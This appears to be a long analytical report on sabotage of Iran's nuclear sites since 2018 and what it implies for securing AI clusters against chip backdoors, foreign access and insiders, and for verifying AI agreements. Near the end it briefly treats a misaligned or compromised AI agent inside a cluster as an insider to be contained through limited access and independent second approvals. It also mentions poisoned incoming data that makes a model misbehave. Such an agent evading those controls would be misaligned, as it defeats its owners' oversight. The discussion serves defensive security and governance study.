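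### Known breaches from 2018 to 2026

The table lists the main known breaches of nuclear sites and important civilian systems, with the most likely route for each.

| Date | What happened | Route | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Agents stole more than 100,000 documents on past nuclear weapons research from a Tehran warehouse | People | Israel, which displayed the documents; President Rouhani conceded the theft in 2021 |
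| May 2020 | Computer failures at the Shahid Rajaee port held up ships and lorries | Code | Iran's port authority confirmed an attack; Israel did not |
| July 2020 | An explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly building at Natanz | Probably altered parts | Iran confirmed sabotage; Mossad's former head all but did |
| November 2020 | Attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | People and force | Iran confirmed the killing; Israel did not claim it |
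| April 2021 | An explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges | Altered parts or people | Iran confirmed sabotage; Mossad's former head all but did; the route is unconfirmed |
| June 2021 | An attack damaged the Karaj workshop | Force, reportedly a small drone | Iran blamed Israel; IAEA inspectors saw the wrecked cameras |
| July 2021 | Trains ran late and station boards displayed false messages | Code | Security companies analysed the malware |
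| October 2021, December 2023 | Fuel stations stopped working across Iran, about 70 per cent of them in 2023 | Code | Iranian officials confirmed both attacks |
| June 2022 | Hackers attacked Khuzestan Steel | Code | Videos support the damage; the company said the attack failed |
| October 2022 | Hackers published emails from a subsidiary of the AEOI | Code | The AEOI confirmed a breach of a mail server |
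| June 2025 | Israel, then the United States, bombed nuclear sites | Force, with help from agents | Both governments; the IAEA confirmed damage |
| From 28 February 2026 | Israel and the United States attacked again | Force | Both governments |

Every confirmed cyber attack in the table hit a civilian system or an office. The attacks that damaged nuclear sites used explosives, drones or bombs. Later accounts, including those from Iran, describe explosives as the cause of the April 2021 power failure, which Israeli media first reported as a cyber attack. There were also reports in October 2024 of Israeli cyber attacks on nuclear facilities, but no published evidence of damage.

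The attackers gained more from human agents than from any other route. The thieves in 2018 knew which warehouse to enter, and whoever blew up the power system at Natanz knew where it was vulnerable. In 2022 Iranian officials acknowledged that Mossad had penetrated deep into their intelligence services. The New York Times reported in July 2026 that Mossad had spent three years cultivating Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, who was president during the Stuxnet attack. His office called the story a fabrication. If it is true, counterintelligence officers who concentrated on engineers and contractors were watching too narrow a group.

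Iran did best at recovering from attacks. Within a week of the April 2021 explosion, it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent at Natanz, its highest level yet. Most of the main plant's IR-1 cascades were receiving gas by that November, and the Karaj workshop resumed work about two months after it was attacked. Iran recovered mainly because it had spare centrifuges and workshops that could make more, and because it was willing to move production elsewhere. Making centrifuges at home helped a good deal, since a foreign supplier would not have replaced them. Hunting for spies and closing the internet gateways did little for recovery.

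### Claims of foiled attacks

Iranian officials say the record leaves out their successes. They claim to have stopped the sabotage of pumps for the Arak reactor, malware in a new uranium conversion plant and a plot to supply faulty missile parts. In November 2018 the communications minister, Azari-Jahromi, accused Israel of a failed cyber attack on Iran's telecommunications.

If such claims are true, the measures worked better than the table suggests. Outsiders can't check most of them, because a foiled attack leaves no damage in satellite images and no drop in the inspectors' counts. The defenders hold all the evidence, and the attackers could confirm a foiled attack only by admitting that they tried and failed.

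Outsiders could check a few of Iran's claims of success, and the evidence went against them. Salehi said his staff had stopped Stuxnet in time, but Ahmadinejad contradicted him six days later. When saboteurs attacked Karaj in 2021, Iranian media first reported that the authorities had foiled the attempt and that there was no damage, but inspectors later found one of their cameras destroyed. The head of Khuzestan Steel said the 2022 attack had failed, but videos suggest otherwise. These cases don't prove that Iran's other claims are false. Leaked evidence of damage can expose a false claim of success, but a true one may never be confirmed, so the claims that can be checked are bound to look worse than the rest.

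Iran's claims about malware would be much easier to check if it published the malware. In April 2011 Jalali announced that Iran had discovered a worm called Stars, but Iran released no sample, so foreign researchers could not examine it. In May 2012 Iran's computer emergency team announced the discovery of Flame, a large spying program that had infected many Iranian computers, and offered a tool to remove it. Foreign laboratories announced Flame at about the same time, and researchers elsewhere had copies and could confirm that it was real. Two years earlier the same team had run no tests of its own on Stuxnet, so Iran had improved at least in detecting malware. But it had failed to keep Flame out, and the program had collected information before anyone noticed it.

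### Why no second Stuxnet is known

No malware is publicly known to have damaged an Iranian centrifuge since 2010. Perhaps Iran's measures worked against malware and led attackers to use explosives and agents instead. The attacks on the port, railways and fuel stations fit this idea, because they show that hackers were still able and willing to do harm in Iran. The hackers may have chosen civilian systems because the nuclear plants had become too difficult to attack.

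The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that the measures pushed attackers from code to other methods. If they had, those methods should have appeared, or become more common, soon after 2010. But the killings of scientists began in January 2010, before anyone had discovered Stuxnet, and reports of doctored power units from Turkey are just as old, so the attackers were already using several methods at once. The known explosions at Natanz came about ten years later, after the United States had left the nuclear deal, so a change in security at the plant around 2011 is a poor explanation for bombs in 2020.

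The attacks on civilian targets also had a different purpose from Stuxnet's. Whoever put false messages on station boards wanted the public to see them, and Predatory Sparrow published a video of its attack on the steelworks. Stuxnet's makers, by contrast, needed operators to mistake sabotage for ordinary breakdowns. A group that wants to embarrass the government has little reason to spend years getting into an air-gapped centrifuge hall, whether or not Iran guards it well.

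The discovery of Stuxnet gave Iran some protection independent of its own measures. Researchers around the world published how the worm worked, so engineers at Natanz knew that a controller could run malicious code while the screens looked normal. An attacker would then have needed a different method.

Iran may also never have put the measures in place thoroughly enough to test them. This may be true of the domestic control systems, since it is unclear whether Natanz ever used them, but it doesn't excuse every failure. If the accounts of explosives inside a centrifuge platform or foundation are true, Iran's checks on imported parts at Natanz failed at least once. The search for spies had been going on for years, and the theft of the archive and the power failure tested it. Every security system has gaps, so counting only attacks on a complete system would rule out ever finding that a measure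 had failed.

The attackers may instead have changed methods for their own reasons, and this explains the timing best. According to Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, President George W. Bush reportedly approved the operation after asking for an alternative to supporting an Israeli air strike or continuing negotiations, both of which he disliked. A cyberattack appealed to him because he did not want to use force. By June 2025 the Israeli and American governments were willing to bomb Iran openly, so they had much less need for a slow, secret weapon.

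Sabotage by code also has drawbacks unrelated to Iran's defences. Aanonsen summarises an argument by the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer that improving the speed, intensity or control of a cyber operation usually makes one of the others worse. Stuxnet is a fair example, since its more aggressive later versions escaped to computers around the world, where researchers found them. A bomb hidden in equipment is cruder, but it does its damage at once, and nobody has to keep it secret afterwards.

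Lindsay has since come to see Stuxnet as one part of two decades of discreet campaigns, according to a notice for one of his talks at the Hertie School in Berlin. If that is right, the attackers had agents, altered parts and code available throughout and used whichever suited the job, rather than replacing code with another method in 2010.

The evidence for all of this is thin. Aanonsen warns that the sources on the operation are opaque and selective, and notes that one of the main books about it draws on interviews with American officials who took part. These officials may present the operation as wiser and more successful than it was. Aanonsen also slightly overstates the damage, citing Albright and his co-authors' estimate of about 1,000 centrifuges as "over a thousand".

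The attackers' choices probably explain most of the change, and Iran's measures a smaller part. A published sample of malware that Iran had caught in the control system at Natanz would suggest that the measures mattered more, as would a credible account from an attacker who had tried code there again and given up.

### Where sabotage ends and open attack begins

A plant can be protected from air attack only by being deep underground, spread out, hidden or well covered by air defences, so better controllers would not have saved Natanz from bombs in 2025. Iran had worked on this kind of protection before it knew about Stuxnet. It told the IAEA that the mountain site at Fordow had begun as an area for "passive defence contingency shelters", and that it had chosen the site for an enrichment plant in the second half of 2007. The agency confirmed that the plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges,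 far fewer than Natanz. Fordow's depth gave good protection against saboteurs with small bombs and against most aircraft, but in June 2025 the United States attacked it with some of its largest conventional bombs.

The bombing is therefore not proof that the parts checks or Iranian software had failed, and neither is Israel's bombing of steel plants in March 2026. Hackers had also targeted some of those plants in 2022, but even perfect defenses against hacking could not have protected them from missiles.

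Secret and open attacks can still depend on each other. In June 2025 Mossad released footage that it said showed its agents inside Iran, where they had reportedly assembled drones to attack air defences and missiles. Israel also reportedly hacked the phones of Revolutionary Guard commanders' drivers and bodyguards. Iran's search for spies should have stopped the agents, and rules about phones could have prevented the hacking. Both operations made the air attack easier, so Iran's security services bear some of the blame for its results, even though they could not have stopped the aircraft.

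Saboteurs cut the electricity supply at Natanz with an explosion in April 2021, and Israeli aircraft hit the plant's power equipment in June 2025. After the second attack, Grossi said that the sudden loss of power had very probably wrecked centrifuges in the underground halls. Spinning rotors need a controlled shutdown, which a backup supply deep inside the plant might have allowed. Iran had four years between the attacks to install such a supply, but it is not publicly known whether it did so, or whether the backup failed too.

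One practical way to divide the blame is by what each attacker had to hide or find out. The saboteurs of 2020 and 2021 had to get explosives past guards and inspectors, so any success they had was a failure of those checks. The pilots who attacked Natanz in 2025 didn't need a spy to find it, because its location had been public for more than 20 years. The attackers who killed scientists in the same war had to know where each of them slept, which someone had found out.

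## Protecting AI clusters from foreign hardware and foreign access

A government that fears sabotage of its AI clusters can take many of the steps Iran took, and China has already taken some of them. China's internet regulator has questioned the American chip designer Nvidia about backdoors in its chips, officials have reportedly ordered foreign chips out of some data centres, and German and French controllers at a large dam have been replaced with Chinese ones. Neither the regulator's statement on Nvidia nor the published remarks of the company behind the dam's new controllers mention Iran, so most of the parallels are inferred from China's actions.

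### Why a government might expect sabotage

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends an argument that Dan Hendrycks made earlier that year with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. The three argued that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an advantage that nobody could overcome, and that a capable state would probably threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed to endanger its survival.

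*AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on AI as an instrument of national power, treats attacks on data centres that serve armed forces as plausible. It lists bombing and attacks through space systems, computer networks and supply chains. It also describes stirring up local opposition to data centres and to the power and water projects they need, a method with no obvious counterpart at Natanz.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and security specialists, has written a detailed plan for defence. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They expect the danger to be greatest when a company is close to automating its own AI research, because rivals would then have strong reasons to steal the work or stop it.

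These arguments are about incentives and don't show that any government has prepared such an attack. The worry is more reasonable as AI systems get better at breaking into networks, since an operation that once needed a large team may soon need only a few people. But breaking into a simulated network would not prove that an AI system could get into an air-gapped cluster, because somebody still has to carry the code inside.

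### What a cluster contains and who makes it

Like a plant's control system, an AI cluster combines equipment from many suppliers. The last column of the table gives rough judgements of how easily China could replace each layer.

| Layer | Main suppliers | How replaceable in China |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design them; TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them | Hard: Huawei, Cambricon and others design alternatives, but these are slower and scarce |
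| Memory | Micron in the United States; Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea | Hard for the fastest kinds |
| Firmware | Usually the maker of the chip or circuit board | Hard to replace without replacing the hardware |
| Management controllers | ASPEED in Taiwan designs many of the chips | Fairly easy, because they need little computing power |
| Network switches | Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; Huawei in China | Fairly easy, except for the fastest |
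| Power and cooling controls | Siemens, Schneider Electric and others, including Chinese firms | Easy |

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes most parts of this industry as oligopolies, in which a few companies supply nearly everyone, but says the many smaller components are much harder to trace. A buyer may therefore know who designed the AI chips but have little idea who made the parts around them.

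Firmware signing protects only some buyers. Modern AI chips generally accept only firmware that carries the maker's digital signature, so a dishonest dealer can't easily load an altered version. This doesn't help a buyer who distrusts the maker, because the signature proves only that the maker approved the firmware.

A management controller is a small computer on a server's circuit board. Staff use it to restart the server, check its temperature and replace its firmware remotely, even when the main processor is off. At Natanz, an attacker had to wait for an engineer to plug a laptop into each industrial controller. A cluster's management controllers usually share a network, so an intruder on that network may be able to reach thousands of servers at once.

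Switches carry data between the chips. During training, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results, so a few bad switches can hold up all the chips.

The power and cooling equipment is the part of an AI cluster most like Natanz, because PLCs run the pumps, valves and fans. An attacker could slow the cooling pumps while showing operators normal readings, much as Stuxnet did in its valve attack. Such an attack would probably do less damage, because AI chips measure their own temperature independently of the pump controllers and slow down or switch off when they get too hot.

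### The charge against Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reports that the regulator was concerned someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. A hidden means of access to a chip is called a back door, and one that can disable the chip is called a kill switch.

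Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), a newsletter article, translates the Chinese regulator's statement. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It published no evidence that an H20 contained either feature. It told Nvidia to explain itself and submit documents, but did not declare the company guilty.

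Nvidia denied the charge the same evening. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argues that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could also use. It cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that had a back door for the government and in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia's interest in keeping its customers is a reason to doubt the denial, but also a reason to believe it, because the discovery of one back door could cost the company sales all over the world.

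Iran's case against Siemens was weaker than the case against the H20 in one respect. Jalali could not point to a public American plan to put sabotage features into Siemens controllers, whereas members of Congress had openly proposed requiring advanced chips to report their location. That proposal gives buyers good reason to wonder what later chips will contain, although a location check is not a kill switch and a proposal for future chips is not evidence about the H20. Location checks could also help to monitor an AI agreement.

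Chinese engineers would find it hard to determine by examination whether the chips contain a hidden circuit. A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and one with a hidden circuit that activates only on a particular signal can pass every ordinary test. As with Iran's imported parts, comparing units could reveal a change that a dealer had made, but not one in the manufacturer's design.

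Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, warned of back doors in foreign chips and software. It suggested domestic chips and operating systems for "key confidential positions", and advised everyone to check device logs and watch for unusual traffic. Watching traffic is cheaper than switching to domestic products. A remote shutdown normally requires a signal to reach the chip, so a cluster with no outside connection would be safe from it, unless its chips shut themselves down when they stop receiving a signal, as some licensed software does. The buyer would discover this soon after disconnecting the cluster.

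### How far China has turned to its own chips

China had acted against an American chip company before. In May 2023 the regulator ruled that the memory maker Micron had failed a security review, which forced some operators of critical infrastructure to stop using its products. Other Chinese companies became wary of Micron, and in 2025 Micron decided to stop selling server chips in China.

In 2024 Shanghai set a target for its AI data centres to use more than 50 per cent domestic chips by 2025. An unnamed industry adviser told the South China Morning Post that the quota had since become compulsory nationwide, according to PC Gamer's *China has reportedly told its data center operators to source more than*. In November 2025 two unnamed sources told Reuters about a stricter order, according to Asia Financial's *China Blocks Use of Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centres*. State-funded data centres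 that were less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide on the rest case by case. The sources didn't know whether the order covered the whole country, but one said it had already halted a project in the north-west.

In 2026, China drafted a larger plan, a five-year programme for a national network of data centres that would use 80 per cent Chinese technology (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). Limited chip production could disrupt the plan's 2028 timetable (James, 2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*).

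Even so, Nvidia hardware remained common in China in late 2026. Nvidia says export controls have effectively shut it out of the Chinese data-centre market, but the research firm IDC estimated that it still accounted for 34 per cent of AI-chip shipments there in the first half of the year. Reuters' *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects* reports both claims and notes that they measure different things. Reuters examined more than 150 documents and found over $3 billion of Chinese projects designed around restricted Nvidia chips. That total includes buildings and power systems, as well as projects that are still only plans.

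Chinese companies would buy more Nvidia chips if they could. They have ordered about 6 million of one model, worth about $70 billion, but expect to receive only tens of thousands within four months because Nvidia can't make enough, according to The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*.

Export-restricted AI hardware often passes through several intermediaries, as Iran's purchases did. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes loan documents for a Shanghai data centre. They list Nvidia equipment that requires an American licence to ship to China, including a rack of 72 chips. A finance company owned by a Shanghai government agency lent money against another item, so a state body helped to pay for foreign hardware while other officials were trying to remove it.

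Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* reports that Chinese military units tried to get Nvidia chips in about 500 of 3,800 procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Some of these units simulate nuclear explosions. The armed forces should have been the first to avoid Nvidia if the government seriously feared sabotage, so the attempts are some evidence that it did not. But the records don't always show that the chips were delivered, and Nvidia said the quantities were tiny. Most of the records probably date from before the summons of July 2025. The units may also have planned to keep the chips off outside networks so that a remote signal could not reach them.

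American restrictions explain the latest shift by Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance towards Chinese chips better than fear does. Chinese AI developers had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, mostly in South-East Asia. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) quotes an investor saying that export controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on this remote use. The three companies then began moving part of their 2027 budgets to Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Tencent was considering moving as much as half.

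Renting a cluster abroad leaves a developer exposed to the owner of the building, who can watch the chips, alter them or switch them off, and to a foreign government, which can end the arrangement without sabotaging anything. The developer Moonshot AI warned that losing its overseas computing could lengthen the time between major releases from six months to more than a year.

The companies have behaved like the Isfahan refinery, which ordered a German control system within months of being allowed to. The Chinese government has been more consistent. When Washington eased its controls on another Nvidia chip, the H200, in 2026, Beijing was reportedly reluctant to buy it. Either fear of sabotage or a wish to give Huawei more customers would explain that reluctance. The November 2025 order fits industrial policy slightly better, because officials sorted data centres by funding and construction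 progress. A government worried mainly about sabotage would sort them by how sensitive their work was.

"Domestic" is as vague for chips as it was for Iranian controllers. Some Chinese companies design their own AI chips but have relied on TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea to make them. In November 2026, Reuters reported that TSMC had suspended some of the advanced orders. A Chinese-designed chip made abroad may be safer from an American designer's back door, but the foreign factory could still change it or refuse to make it.

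### The controllers at the Xiluodu dam

China has had an easier time with industrial controllers. On 4 August 2025 the processor company Loongson announced that Chinese controllers had replaced all the ones made by Siemens and the French company Schneider Electric at Xiluodu, a dam on the Jinsha River with 18 turbine generators. The EurAsian Times' *Iran’s Nuke Reactor Attack Spurs China; Ditches German, French PLCs* reports that the new model, the NJ400, uses a Loongson processor and also runs at the Three Gorges and Xiangjiaba dams. Both this article and a trade press report, Flin's (2025) *China replaces French and German controllers at Xiluodo Dam*, rely on Loongson's own account.

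The old controllers included the Siemens S7-300 family, which includes one of Stuxnet's two targets at Natanz. The EurAsian Times draws the connection to Stuxnet, while Loongson's quoted statement is about "independent and controllable technology". The article isn't careful about the Iranian case, since its headline calls the enrichment plant a reactor.

The dates are also puzzling because, according to the same article, Loongson had introduced the processor used in the new controllers only the month before. Engineers could hardly have designed it into a controller and refitted a working dam in that time. They may have had early samples, or some of the controllers may contain older Loongson chips, since the NJ400 was on display as early as 2017.

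Other Chinese claims need the same care. In 2022 China Daily, a state newspaper, described a hydropower control system from the Huaneng group as 100 per cent home-grown. It listed four core systems: computer monitoring, the governor (which regulates a turbine's speed), excitation (which controls a generator's magnetic field) and relay protection. Loongson's announcement covers PLCs, which may not run all four. In October 2025 CECEP (2025), a state-owned energy company, announced that it had connected its first wind turbine with a fully Chinese controller. It said this marked "full localization" for China's whole wind industry, but one turbine is weak evidence for that claim.

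If the Xiluodu announcement is broadly true, China can also supply controllers for a data centre's pumps and power equipment, because these controllers don't need especially fast chips. Malware written for a Siemens controller would not work on the Chinese ones, but an attacker could study the NJ400 too, and its use at three large dams makes it easier to obtain.

### What domestic chips cost

There is no good current figure for how much slower Chinese AI chips are, so these numbers are only illustrative. If a domestic chip did 40 per cent of the work of a foreign one and used the same power, an owner would need 2.5 times as many chips (1 ÷ 0.4) and 2.5 times the power to get the same output.

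A quota that replaces only some of the foreign chips costs less than replacing all of them. The table starts with a cluster of 10,000 foreign chips, each using one kilowatt including cooling, and shows what the owner needs to keep output constant.

| Share of chips that are domestic | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10 MW |
| 50% | 14,286 | 14.3 MW |
| 80% | 19,231 | 19.2 MW |
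| All | 25,000 | 25 MW |

The real cost of a mixed cluster would be higher, because programs written for Nvidia's CUDA software don't run directly on Huawei's chips. PC Gamer reports that data centres have had trouble combining the two.

If the owner can't get more power or chips, the work takes longer. A training run that lasts four months on foreign chips would last ten on the same number of domestic ones. In China, domestic chip production can't keep up with demand. Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in early 2027, nine months ahead of plan, which may narrow the gap.

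Whether the added security justifies the lost output depends on how likely sabotage is. With power for only 10,000 chips, the domestic cluster produces 40 per cent as much as the foreign one. An owner who cares only about average output should switch only if the chance of losing all of the foreign cluster's output is above 60 per cent. That assumes the domestic chips are perfectly safe. If they have a 10 per cent chance of the same loss, the threshold rises to 64 per cent. Such high thresholds may explain why Chinese companies keep ordering Nvidia chips.

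A government might care less about average computing power than about having some during a war. It could then replace only some of the foreign chips with domestic ones. If 2,000 of the 10,000 chips are domestic, the cluster loses 12 per cent of its normal output, but it would keep 8 per cent if someone switched off all the foreign chips. This loses much less output than replacing every chip, provided the state knows which work has to continue.

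A cluster's owner could also repeat some calculations on chips from a different maker. If an altered chip gets one calculation in 1,000 wrong and the owner repeats 1 per cent of all calculations, the owner has a 95 per cent chance of finding an error within about 300,000 calculations. This method can't prevent a sudden shutdown, and very small errors could go unnoticed because different chips round numbers slightly differently. But it would catch some silent sabotage for about 1 per cent more work on equally fast chips, whereas switching entirely to domestic chips needs 150 per cent more hardware.

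More chips also mean more breakdowns. If 5 per cent of chips fail each year, a cluster of 10,000 loses about ten a week and one of 25,000 loses about 24. Frequent ordinary failures would help hide sabotage, as they did at Natanz.

### Cutting a cluster off from outside networks

Thiergart and colleagues propose air-gapping the network where a company develops and trains its most capable models. The computers holding the models would sit in an even more isolated part of it, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Only approved and digitally signed programs could run there.

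The speed limit on outgoing data is meant to stop theft. If a model takes up one terabyte and the outgoing link carries one megabit per second, copying the model out would take about 93 days, which gives the guards time to notice. The limit does nothing to stop a small malicious file from coming in.

AI developers change their code all the time and need to bring new data and software into the cluster, whereas Natanz could run for months with the same controller programs. Thiergart and colleagues want staff to hold outside data in a separate area and screen it, because an attacker can hide material in it that damages a model or makes it misbehave. They admit that no available method reliably detects such material when the attacker is skilled. A completely air-gapped cluster also can't serve the public, so its owner would need separate machines for customers.

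Spreading equipment over several sites helps protect it against bombs but makes it harder to isolate. A training run split between sites requires sending large amounts of data between them, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that anyone can secure such long connections against a powerful state. They suggest that staff might have to carry the data on encrypted drives, which could make this kind of training impractical. Carrying drives between protected sites is also a risk, because Stuxnet travelled that way.

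Where connections are unavoidable, the draft standard calls for two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. If each supplier independently has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised, there is a 1 per cent chance that both are. This lets an owner use equipment it doesn't fully trust, and it doesn't require a domestic industry. The approach works less well for AI chips, because an owner can't put two in a row so that one guards the other.

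### Restrictions on staff

The draft standard sorts staff into five levels by what they can access. People at the lower levels get basic checks, while investigators interview those at the top and their references. The most sensitive areas require two people, and critical operations on protected models require two approvals. Some staff would also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

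Similar rules might have hindered Mehdi Farid and the visiting engineer van Sabben, if the accounts of what they did are true. But Thiergart and colleagues are unsure that private companies can vet people well enough to counter a foreign state, and think governments may have to help.

AI researchers are harder to restrict than nuclear engineers because they can more easily leave. An engineer who knew how to run centrifuges had essentially one lawful employer in Iran, whereas a good AI researcher can find work in several countries. If a state takes away researchers' passports or bars them from meeting foreign colleagues, some will leave before the rules apply to them, and students abroad may decide not to come home. Those who leave take knowledge that a rival may value more than sabotage. Restricting access to particular machines and files is therefore safer than restricting everyone's travel,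 and it doesn't drive away people who never needed that access.

A cluster may also contain AI systems that write code or run experiments. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a system as another kind of insider if it is misaligned (pursuing aims its owner did not intend) or compromised (controlled by an attacker). Interviews, background checks and the threat of prison are useless against it. Limiting its access still works, and so does requiring a second approval, as long as the approval doesn't come from a copy of the same system. The first version of the standard has no measures specifically for this threat.

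### How a cluster differs from Natanz

Iran recovered from sabotage largely because it could make its own centrifuges, but few countries can make advanced AI chips, and even China can't make enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) names Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel among the companies whose honesty would matter to rivals sharing a trusted data centre. It mentions open-source processors as a more trustworthy alternative, but these are far slower than the best AI chips.

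AI chips also go out of date much faster than centrifuges. Natanz was still using thousands of its old IR-1 centrifuges in 2021, but newer chips may make an AI chip uneconomical to run after about four years. Six months of testing by inspectors would use up an eighth of that time. Tested spares also lose value in storage, so stockpiling them in case of sabotage would cost a cluster's owner more than it cost Iran.

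The software used with the chips changes even faster, and much of it comes from foreign companies or from volunteers around the world. Each update lets outsiders change the cluster's programs, but the owner needs updates to fix known flaws. A centrifuge plant can put off an update for far longer than an AI developer can.

AI clusters have a large advantage over centrifuge halls because their most valuable product, the trained model, is easy to copy. An owner can store the model at another site and save the state of a training run every few hours, so sabotage that destroys the hardware causes delay and expense but doesn't destroy the work. However, each extra copy must also be protected from theft.

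Iran has few of these problems yet, because its AI programme is small. *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025), a report by the American security company Recorded Future, describes a goal of reaching the world's top ten in AI by 2032 and reported budgets of roughly $50 million to $100 million. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, over $4 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2027. At $11,000 a chip, Iran's $100 million would buy about 9,000, with nothing left for buildings or power. Sanctions would also push Iran back to buying through middlemen, whom it learned to distrust when it bought valves and pumps.

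Iranian officials have extended their suspicion of foreigners to AI. Before they approved a national AI organisation in 2024, they reviewed 18,000 supporting documents for signs of Western influence. That August, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei urged Iran to master the technology and warned that an international body like the IAEA might one day control its use.

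## What closed AI clusters would mean for monitoring agreements

No international body inspects AI clusters the way the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. If governments ever agree to limit AI, for instance by capping the computing power used to train one model, each will want to verify that the others are complying. Some of the precautions that protect a cluster from saboteurs would make verification much harder, while others would hardly affect it.

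### Six ways to check on a cluster

A few companies supply most advanced AI chips, so monitors can start with their sales records, which show roughly how much computing power each country has bought. These records can overstate a country's supply if approved sales never ship, and understate it if chips are smuggled in. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but that none had shipped. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China in three months. Once a country makes its own chips, outsiders have to estimate its factories' output or believe what it declares.

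A location check measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted computer at a known site. The chip's reply includes a digital signature that proves its identity. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a computer in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, counting the round trip, can't be more than 600 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because busy networks also cause delays. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as new but not invasive. The method needs a network connection and a chip whose signature the checker trusts.

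Chips could also record how their owner uses them, including how much computing a training run takes. Inspectors could collect the records on a visit, so the cluster could stay offline. But the recorder has to be built into the chip, and Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect that chips with a new feature of this kind would take several years to become a meaningful share of the total. If a state used only chips made by its own companies, its rivals would have to trust a recorder that those companies had made.

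Inspectors on site can count chips and examine cables without relying on foreign hardware or an outside connection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the most straightforward method and as usable now, although it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. An inspector could also direct a video tour of the building remotely. The host might accept that more readily than a visit, but an air-gapped site would have to allow a live video link or find another way to send the pictures.

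Satellites can show new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines without the host's permission, but they reveal the size of a site much better than what its chips are doing. For example, a site that uses 100 megawatts could hold 100,000 chips if each needs one kilowatt including cooling. If they are domestic chips that do 40 per cent of the work of foreign ones, the site has the computing power of only 40,000 foreign chips. Observers who don't know which kind is inside could therefore misjudge the site's computing power by a factor of 2.5.

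Staff interviews are quick to arrange, but Harack and colleagues doubt that they are secure or reliable enough to support an agreement on their own. Interviews also require that employees can speak safely. In a country that executes people for passing information abroad, as Iran does, employees will probably say only what the security service has approved.

### What inspectors would lose

| Method | Depends on foreign hardware | Needs a network connection | Needs the host's consent | What remains if the state uses its own chips, disconnects them and keeps inspectors out |
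|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Yes, unless domestic makers share theirs | No | Not for imported chips | Records of earlier imports |
| Location checks | Yes, unless domestic chips have a trusted signature | Yes | Yes, because the owner can disconnect the chips | Nothing |
| Usage records in chips | Yes, unless both sides trust a domestic recorder | No, if inspectors collect them | Yes | Nothing |
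| On-site inspection | No | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Satellite and power data | No | No | Not for satellite pictures | The size of the site, with a wider margin of error |
| Staff interviews | No | No | Yes | Nothing, apart from what defectors say |

Of these three precautions, only refusing inspection rules out most of the monitoring methods. An air gap stops remote location checks, and using domestic chips removes the sales records, but inspectors could still count the Chinese chips in an air-gapped hall. A state can therefore protect itself against much sabotage while still allowing inspections.

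An air gap might help with some checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. A cluster with a single narrow link would be easier to monitor this way than one with many fast links. Inspectors would still have to visit to check for a second link, and the device would not directly record the computing inside.

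### The fear that monitors will help saboteurs

One view is that every act of sabotage or covert access makes future monitoring less likely. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expects chip users to worry that inspections would expose their data and software to spies and saboteurs. An agreement might also require states to disclose where their data centres are, and a government that has seen other states bomb Natanz has good reason to hesitate before doing so.

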